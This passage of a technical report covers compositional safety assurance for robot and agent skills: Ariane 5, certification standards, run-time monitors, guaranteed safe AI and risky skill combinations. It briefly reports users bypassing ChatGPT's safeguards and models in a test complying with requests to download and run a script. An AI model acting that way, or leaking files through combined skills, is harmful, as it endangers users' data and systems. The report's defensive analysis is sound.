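if a component's internal faults are at level i, and every component it interacts with delivers a guarantee of level i or better, then it delivers a guarantee of level i or better.

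In the supply robot, the base might guarantee gentle acceleration at level 0 and an emergency stop without tipping over at level 1. The arm might guarantee that it won't tilt the box at level 0 and that it will keep a firm grip at level 1. If a fault makes the base stop suddenly and the arm tilts the box but keeps hold of it, both are at level 1 and the requirement holds. If the arm instead swings so hard that the robot falls over, a fault in one component has caused a worse failure in another.

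Most of the skill contracts described so far cover only normal operation. Rushby also requires each component to perform its own function safely under every combination of faults it is designed to withstand.

He also recommends that no component control another's progress. A program that waits for a failed program to acknowledge a message may wait forever, like the two robots at the doorway.

Partitioning doesn't prevent every interaction between components. In *Compositional Assurance*, Rushby distinguishes unintended interfaces, such as shared computing resources, from overlooked ones, such as interaction through the "plant", the physical system that the software controls. For household skills, the plant includes the kitchen, so keeping the skills' programs apart in the computer would not have prevented the failures that Wagh and colleagues traced to open drawers.

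### Parts for an unknown car

A company that makes microcontrollers for cars usually doesn't know which cars will contain them. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, therefore allows a supplier to develop a "safety element out of context". The supplier makes assumptions about what the car will require of the part and what the rest of the car will do, then develops the part to meet those assumed requirements. The carmaker must later confirm that the assumptions match the actual design.

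Suppose the supplier of a motor controller assumes that cutting the power within 50 milliseconds of a fault is soon enough. If a car becomes dangerous 30 milliseconds after a fault, the controller meets its specification but is unsuitable for that car. The carmaker can ask for a faster controller or redesign the car so that 50 milliseconds is soon enough. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has a similar arrangement for a "compliant item", which comes with a safety manual describing what the integrator may rely on and must do.

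The supplier's evidence then has to become part of the product's safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the whole product is safe enough for a particular use. In a modular safety case, each part of the product has its own module, which contains an argument and lists the claims it supports, its assumptions and the claims it needs from other modules. Another module contains the argument that the parts can't interfere with each other in ways the lists leave out, for instance because the platform partitions them.

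If engineers replace the robot's driving skill, they write a new argument for that skill and check that its claims still support the arguments that rely on them. They can leave the rest of the safety case unchanged if the boundaries between its modules were drawn with that kind of change in mind. An unexpected change, such as a new driving skill that blocks the arm's camera, may affect several modules.

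Unlike a formal contract, a safety case can include claims that have no exact mathematical form, such as "the test scenes were representative of hospital corridors". This makes a safety case easier to write for a learned skill. But people have to judge whether one module's claim supports another's assumption, and they can overlook a mismatch.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up 39 seconds after its main engine ignited. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's design, especially its software, was almost the same as on Ariane 4, where this type of failure had never occurred.

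The fault was in a routine that aligned the sensors before launch. On Ariane 4, the routine kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. This allowed controllers to restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds, without waiting at least 45 minutes for a new alignment. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the routine to run after lift-off, but the engineers kept the feature so that the two rockets would have the same software.

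The routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after ignition, the number exceeded that limit and the conversion caused an error. The unit then shut down, as its specification required. The backup unit ran identical software and had failed for the same reason about 0.05 seconds earlier. The main computer treated the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned sharply and broke apart.

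The engineers had considered this kind of error. They identified seven variables that could cause it but protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They reasoned that the other three either had physical limits or had a large safety margin. The inquiry board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data. The project partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification.

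In contract terms, the software relied on the assumption that the number would stay within the 16-bit range. This was true for Ariane 4 but not Ariane 5, and the assumption didn't appear anywhere that would have prompted the Ariane 5 engineers to check it. Each successful Ariane 4 flight was evidence only about trajectories like Ariane 4's. A modern acceptance letter would require the integrator to check the developer's stated assumptions, but that wouldn't catch an assumption the developer hadn't noticed.

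Testing the whole system can reveal such assumptions. The engineers simulated many complete flights but replaced the inertial units with simplified software models, partly because they considered the real units fully qualified. The board concluded that a ground test of the real unit with a simulated Ariane 5 trajectory would have exposed the fault.

The accident also illustrates Rushby's point about failure. Shutting down a faulty unit makes sense if the fault is a random hardware failure, because the other unit is probably healthy, but it doesn't help if both units share a design error. The board recommended that sensors always keep sending their best estimates, that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software, and that no function run in flight unless it is needed.

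### What changes when the part is learned

The assumption that failed on Ariane 5 concerned one number with an exact limit, which an engineer could have checked against the planned trajectory. The conditions a camera-based skill depends on are much harder to write down. A supplier can list the conditions covered in training and testing, but that list is not a usage domain in the aviation sense, because it isn't exhaustive and the skill may still fail when the user stays within it.

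Engineers can also limit the effects of a change more easily in ordinary software than in a neural network. They can trace a requirement to the lines of code that implement it, then retest those lines and whatever depends on them. Retraining a neural network may alter all of its weights, and no single weight corresponds to "recognise the shelf". Retraining it to recognise the shelf better in dim light could therefore make it worse at doing so in bright light, so engineers would normally have to gather evidence for the whole skill again.

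If the retrained skill still meets its old contract, the evidence for the rest of the system remains valid. For the race car of Ivanov and colleagues, checking this would require repeating a large verification for the retrained network, but the argument that joins the track segments could be kept. For a skill whose contract rests on test runs, checking would require a new set of runs.

### Machine-learning standards in late 2026

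Aviation has no finished standard for certifying learned components. SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE are jointly writing one, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025 they expected to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed it as under development, and the working group's EUROCAE page gives a target date of 31 December 2026.

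The committee's presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), explains that the draft groups one or more trained models with the data processing they need into a "machine learning constituent", which engineers assure as a single unit. The first issue covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and does not allow the model to keep learning in use. Reinforcement learning is left for the second issue. Under the first issue, a skill trained by imitating demonstrations might therefore qualify, but one trained by trial and error would not.

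The first issue also excludes the most critical functions. Aviation standards assign assurance levels from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no effect on safety. The draft does not cover levels A and B, so engineers could not use it for a learned controller whose failure might cause a crash.

The presentation does not mention reusing a trained model in a second aircraft. The committee treats a deployed model as software and intends to keep the existing system-level standards, so the ordinary rules for reuse would presumably apply. Those rules would require the integrator to confirm the conditions for which the supplier trained and tested the model, and those conditions would still be hard to describe.

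In a proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI, EASA (2026) would extend its guidance to reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be absent during the operation. The consultation closed on 12 August 2026. EASA has separately proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, these form a generic framework that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply to individual areas of aviation.

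For cars, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. It supplements ISO 26262 with guidance on AI, including requirements for training data, testing and monitoring in use. A supplier could try to use both documents to offer a trained pedestrian detector as a safety element out of context. The carmaker would then have to confirm the supplier's assumptions about the camera, its position on the car and the streets where the car will drive. A detector trained with a camera at roof height might perform worse with an identical camera in the bumper.

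### Run-time assurance

Engineers can avoid some of these difficulties by assuring simpler components instead of the learned skill itself. In a run-time assurance architecture, an unverified controller normally runs the system while a verified monitor checks whether a verified backup could still keep it safe. If the backup is about to lose that ability, the monitor switches control to the backup. The shields and safety filters described earlier work similarly, although many of them correct individual actions instead of replacing the controller.

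Suppose the supply robot is driving towards the wet floor at 2 metres per second and the backup can brake at 1 metre per second squared. The robot needs 2 metres to stop. If the monitor checks the distance ten times a second, the learned skill might accelerate until the next check. With a maximum acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the robot would travel another 0.205 metres and reach 2.1 metres per second, at which it needs 2.205 metres to stop. If the distance measurement can be wrong by 0.1 metres, the monitor must take over whenever the measured distance is below

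0.205 + 2.205 + 0.1 = 2.51 metres.

This calculation uses the limits of the motors, the brakes and the sensor, but nothing about how the skill chooses its actions, so the proof still holds after the skill is retrained, as it does with a shield. The same monitor can also protect every skill in a chain, in any order, as long as the limits stay the same. If a heavier box weakened the braking, a new calculation would be needed.

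The proof depends on the monitor having accurate information. If a neural network has to find the wet floor in a camera image, the network's reliability limits the robot's safety, however carefully engineers have verified the rest of the monitor. The monitor can't protect against a hazard it doesn't measure, such as a fragile bottle in the robot's path. The backup also can't help if it has the same fault that disabled the main controller, as happened on Ariane 5. Several monitors may issue conflicting commands, for the same reasons that safety filters conflict.

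Run-time assurance, like the safety filters described earlier, can keep the robot dry without ensuring that it delivers the box. A takeover may also stop a skill outside its exit set, leaving the robot in a safe state from which no skill in the library is guaranteed to finish the job.

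## Whether libraries of verified skills could yield assured general-purpose agents

A run-time monitor can keep the supply robot dry, but a general-purpose robot must also finish jobs its engineers did not foresee. One proposal is to verify many narrow skills once, keep them in a library with their contracts, and let a planner combine them for each new request. A program would then check only the plan and rely on the contracts for what happens inside each skill.

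### Verify the skills once, then check each plan

Finding a good plan may take a very capable AI system, but checking one can be simple. If every skill meets its contract and each skill's exit set lies inside the next skill's entry set, the plan works no matter what produced it. The planner could be a language model whose workings nobody understands, because a bad plan would fail the check.

Contracts also save more checking as the library grows. With n skills there are n⁵ chains of five but only n² ordered pairs.

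| Skills in the library | Chains of five | Ordered pairs | New pairs when one skill is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.2 million | 400 | 41 |
| 100 | 10 billion | 10,000 | 201 |
| 1,000 | 1 quadrillion | 1 million | 2,001 |

If all skills start and end in one shared set of states, as the track segments do for Ivanov and colleagues' race car, a new skill needs only its own proof. But a shared set that suits every skill is hard to find. For household skills, it might require the arm to be in its home position, the drawers closed and the floor clear, which rules out any task that leaves a drawer open between two skills.

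In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler gave an early account of general ability built from narrow parts. Under what he calls "Comprehensive AI Services", many bounded services, including some that develop new services, could together do almost any task without a single agent pursuing broad goals of its own. His argument is about how to organise AI and doesn't depend on formal proofs.

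*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines "guaranteed safe AI" by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. In a skill library, the contracts would supply much of the world model.

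Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in powerful systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users bypassed its safety measures within a day of its release. If a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably low, but only while conditions stay the same. For example, other drivers might become more aggressive once they are used to such cars.

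The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, has supported this approach since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind "gatekeepers" that keep it within verified limits.

The plan has since changed. In an interview with ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that AI models had improved faster than he expected. Because he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive anyway, the agency stopped choosing a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the programme's director, Ammann, reported that £18 million had moved from that work to software tools for modelling and proof. She also thinks timely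 international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before.

The programme runs until the end of 2027 and is starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between sites such as power stations. An earlier American programme provides a good precedent, as its verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter. A firewall is also a favourable case because engineers can describe exactly what it receives and sends, whereas a household robot has to deal with people, pets and spills.

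### Objections about the world model

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules, and that even if they did, engineers could hardly measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, estimating that one proposal involving biology would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but considers it no substitute for work on AI safety and thinks that building it instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

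In reply to Dickson, Agustín Martínez Suñé points out that guaranteed safe AI doesn't require a failure rate of zero, because the specification can set an acceptable probability of harm. The point is fair, but it doesn't answer Dickson's objection that the model is missing, because even a 1% bound has to be calculated from a model.

Advocates' better answer is to make the model include more than can really happen, such as any wind up to 10 metres per second. But if the model includes too much, the guarantee becomes too weak to be useful, as with the lower bound of 0 in Kazemi and colleagues' heated-rooms example.

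*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply to both critics, drew this objection from readers. One commenter dismissed the idea that anyone could build models that are both safe to rely on and tight enough to be useful. Another asked how to model human psychology, since the approach is partly meant for AI systems that might exploit it. Such a model would have to allow for almost any reaction to any message, so hardly any message could be proved harmless.

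This objection affects some skills in a library much more than others. Proving that a robot stays below 0.5 metres per second requires a model of its motors, whereas proving that it never frightens a patient would require a model of the patient. This difference remains even if proofs become easier to produce. Ammann expects AI to do much of the search for proofs, and notes that trust will then rest on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to examine carefully.

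### Skills with temporal-logic rules

Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *VASO*, built a small library of this kind for a wheeled robot and a quadcopter. One language model writes the skills, and another uses them to write plans. Each skill contains rules in temporal logic, a template for plans, and a function that translates commands and sensor readings into the symbols used in the rules. One of the wheeled robot's rules is

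always (person observed → stop at the next step).

A program first checks that the skill's own rule doesn't contradict the general safety rules. The second model then writes a plan, and another program turns the plan into a diagram of states and transitions. A model checker searches every path through the diagram for a violation. If it finds one, the first model gets a description of it and rewrites the skill.

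The paper's headline result is 97.2% compliance across 11 rules and 400 plans, with fewer than 100 samples used to improve the skills. The detailed results are slightly lower, at about 95% in one comparison and 96.6% in another. A plan's score is the share of rules it satisfies, so the share of plans that satisfy every rule could be lower than 97.2%. If every plan were checked against five rules and each rule held in 97.2% of plans, up to 14% of plans could break at least one.

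The model checker examined the plans, not the robots' physical behaviour. A plan for the quadcopter is a list of velocities, one per second. One rule requires the quadcopter to stay below 10 metres, and the model checker tests the height that these commands should produce. A gust could lift the real quadcopter above 10 metres without changing the result. When they state the problem, Yang and colleagues combine the plan with a model of the robot and its surroundings, but the check they describe later covers only the plan. They also ran plans on real robots, but the compliance figures come from the model checker.

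The improved skills could also be reused. The researchers tested four of them on five new requests each, such as driving in an L shape after practising straight lines and single turns. Average compliance was between 92% and 100%, and the plans completed the task in 80% to 96% of cases. The method covers only skills that run one at a time.

### Who verifies the planner and the symbols

In principle nobody has to verify the planner, because every plan goes through the checker. But in VASO the language model that writes a skill also writes the rule that states the skill's goal. The first check shows only that this rule is compatible with the safety rules. If a user asks for a box from the far shelf and the model writes a rule about the near shelf, a plan that fetches the wrong box will pass the checker. People supply the general safety rules, so such a mistake is more likely to waste a trip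 than to cause an accident.

Checking every plan doesn't guarantee progress either. A planner that keeps replacing its plan may never finish one, like a meta-policy that keeps switching between "fetch" and "return". A designer could prevent this by accepting a new plan only if it has fewer steps left than the old one. But the robot would then be stuck whenever a blocked corridor required a longer route, so the designer would have to allow a limited number of exceptions.

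The translation from sensors to symbols is harder to check than the plan. Manganaris and colleagues describe it as a labelling function, which assigns each state the set of symbols that are true in it. Their example is a robot in an office building that must never enter the conference room while the room is busy. The designer defines which states count as "busy" in a simulation, but in a real building a neural network might have to infer this from camera images.

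The guarantee for the real robot can't be more reliable than this translation. Suppose a plan provably never enters a tile labelled "wet". The robot labels 50 tiles per trip, and for each tile the chance of labelling a wet tile "dry" is at most 0.1%. The chance of at least one such error is then at most 5%, so engineers can guarantee a dry trip with only 95% probability, even though the plan itself is proven. To guarantee 99.9%, they would have to reduce the error rate to 1 in 50,000 per tile.

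In VASO, "person observed" is true when an object detector reports a person. If the detector misses someone, the robot can keep driving towards them without breaking the formal rule. A language model writes the translation function, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has verified it and that its errors can invalidate the guarantees. Plans scored about as well with model-written functions as with handwritten ones, but two functions can produce similar scores and still disagree about particular states or share the same mistake.

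The symbols must also mean the same thing throughout the library. If one supplier uses "at the shelf" for anywhere within a metre and another uses it for within arm's reach, a checker that compares names will approve a handoff that fails. Ammann raises a related problem for verified components that pass between organisations. The recipient needs a good reason to believe that the proof is about the system they received.

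### Two harmless capabilities and a forbidden result

Skills that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together, even if all the symbols are correct. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a minimal counterexample with three capabilities. Let u₁ be "read private files", u₂ be "send messages over the internet", and f be "leak private files", which is forbidden. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together produce f.

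The closure of a set of capabilities, written cl, contains everything that the set can eventually produce. To calculate it, a program adds the result of every rule whose requirements are all in the set, and repeats this until nothing changes:

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

Two capabilities can each be safe alone but unsafe together. If every rule requires only one capability, however, safe sets always remain safe when combined, because anything the combined set can produce is something one of its members could already produce.

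Spera concludes that a system built from individually validated components has no formal guarantee of safety, however carefully engineers design the components. This conclusion is too strong if the components have contracts. A file reader's contract can guarantee that private files never leak only by assuming that nothing else sends their contents out, and an engineer who adds u₂ and checks that assumption will find the problem. The counterexample does apply to a library whose skills are approved one at a time, without comparing their assumptions.

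As Spera acknowledges, the mathematics is old. The same effect has been known in logic programming since the 1970s, and security researchers have studied attacks that combine permissions for decades. Spera works for the company Minerva CQ and has a provisional patent on the paper's methods, and so has a commercial interest in persuading others that they need this kind of check.

The closure calculation is useful for a library because it is fast and can cover many combinations at once. Removing capabilities from a safe set never makes it unsafe, so if the closure of 20 skills contains no forbidden capabilities, all of the roughly one million sets a user could choose from them are also safe. But a general-purpose library will probably contain both a file reader and a way to send messages, so the closure of the whole library will often include forbidden capabilities. Engineers then need to know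 the smallest combinations that produce them.

The paper states that deciding whether a given set is one of these smallest combinations is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast method is known. This is a mistake, because a program can use the closure algorithm to check quickly that the set produces something forbidden and that it no longer does so when any one member is removed. The difficulty is that there may be too many such combinations to list. If a forbidden result needs ten ingredients and two different skills can supply each of them, there are 1,024 combinations.

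To find out how common joint requirements are, Spera analysed 900 records of tasks that use several software tools, from two public datasets. In 42.6% of them, some step needed two or more capabilities together. For one dataset, a program inferred these dependencies, and people checked a 10% sample. Tests on two more datasets were still pending. The figure includes harmless cases, such as a travel itinerary that needs both a flight booking and a hotel booking, so it does not measure how often joint requirements are dangerous.

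### Pairs of skills in a public registry

*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) looked for dangerous combinations of skills in ClawHub, a public registry of "skills" for AI agents. These skills are packages of instructions and scripts, not learned policies, but users combine them in much the same way. The paper labelled each of 1,520 skills with up to eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network, and defined ten forbidden combinations of capabilities. By this standard, 651 skills were safe individually, but 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs of these skills had a forbidden combination.

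Most of these warnings were false alarms. The scanner looks for patterns in a skill's code and description, so mentioning a capability can trigger a warning. Its labels for "reads files" agreed with a language model's labels barely more often than chance. A person reviewed 200 warnings. After weighting the results by how common each forbidden combination was, the researchers estimated that 18.2% of warnings were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%).

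The 18.2% is a share of warnings, not of pairs or flagged pairs. A pair can trigger several warnings, and the 47,075 flagged pairs triggered 78,878. If 18.2% of those warnings (about 14,400) are real and each came from a different pair, 6.78% of all pairs would be dangerous. The share should be lower, since some pairs have several real warnings. If the warnings for any one pair are either all real or all false, the share is 18.2% of the 22.25% of pairs that were flagged, or about 4.05%.

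The share could be below 4.05% if real warnings tend to cluster in the same pairs. For example, any pair that matches the "lethal trifecta" (access to credentials, access to files and a network connection) also matches two shorter combinations. Allowing for sampling error, the limit of 6.78% rises to about 10.2% at the top of the confidence interval.

All these figures cover only risks that the scanner flagged. The reviewer didn't examine unflagged pairs, so nobody knows how many dangerous ones the scanner missed. The reviewer also saw two language models' verdicts first, and upheld all 159 on which the models agreed. A reviewer who hadn't seen the verdicts might have disagreed more often.

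A rate of 4.05% is high for someone who installs many skills. Ten skills form 45 pairs, so a random choice of ten would contain 1.8 risky pairs on average. Checking pairs is enough for this list of harms, because every forbidden combination of three capabilities contains a forbidden combination of two. For a harm that arises only when three skills are combined, engineers would have to check about 45.8 million triples, or calculate the closure of each user's set of skills whenever the user installs a new one.

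A risky pair of skills makes harm possible, but the agent still has to do something harmful. The researchers asked six models from several companies to download and run a script, with different skills installed. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and 11 of 18 with a pair that the scanner had flagged for this very harm. The flagged pair didn't increase compliance in this test. In separate trials with flagged pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the download command all 39 times, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. For agents without a plan checker, the choice of planner may matter more than the choice of skills.

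### One rule for every skill

Engineers can enforce the same rules on every skill while it runs, instead of checking combinations in advance. *AEROS* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for robots whose skills come in installable modules. A central program checks each requested action against the rules and blocks any that breaks them. *AEROS* argues that safety then holds for the whole system, whichever module supplied the skill.

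This is correct for a rule that the program can actually enforce, for the same reason that a shield still works after its controller is retrained. The simulated system had two modules, 12 skills and six rules, such as which skills may use which parts of the robot. The program made the right decision in all 1,800 permission checks. Qin and colleagues point out that this follows from how they built it, so the test shows only that the code works. It doesn't show whether such rules would prevent the harms that matter.

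| Harm | Can a run-time rule prevent it? |
|---|---|
| The arm picks up a knife | Yes, by blocking the action |
| The robot drives into water | Yes, if it detects the water while it can still stop |
| An agent reads a private file, then sends it to a stranger | Yes, if the program remembers the first action |
| The robot's route and lamp together reveal a secret | Only with a stricter rule, such as never using the lamp |
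| The robot never delivers the box | No, because blocking actions can't make it deliver |
| The robot frightens a patient | Only if someone can define this in terms of what the robot measures |

The program can enforce a rule only if a violation would show up in the current run, which excludes most liveness properties and secrecy requirements. There must also be a safe alternative to the blocked action, and the car between the obstacle and the truck had none.

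Spera's counterexample is an intermediate case. A program that considers each request separately will let an agent read a file and then send a message. To prevent a leak, the program has to remember the first action and enforce a rule such as "send nothing after reading a private file". This works whatever skills the agent has, but it also stops the agent from checking a private calendar and then confirming an appointment.

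A narrower rule would forbid only messages that contain private information. The program would then have to detect that information even after a language model had summarised or translated it, which is another problem of turning observations into reliable symbols. A person could instead approve each exception. This would work for occasional appointments, but a general-purpose agent might need exceptions all day, and people who approve hundreds of requests are likely to stop reading them carefully.
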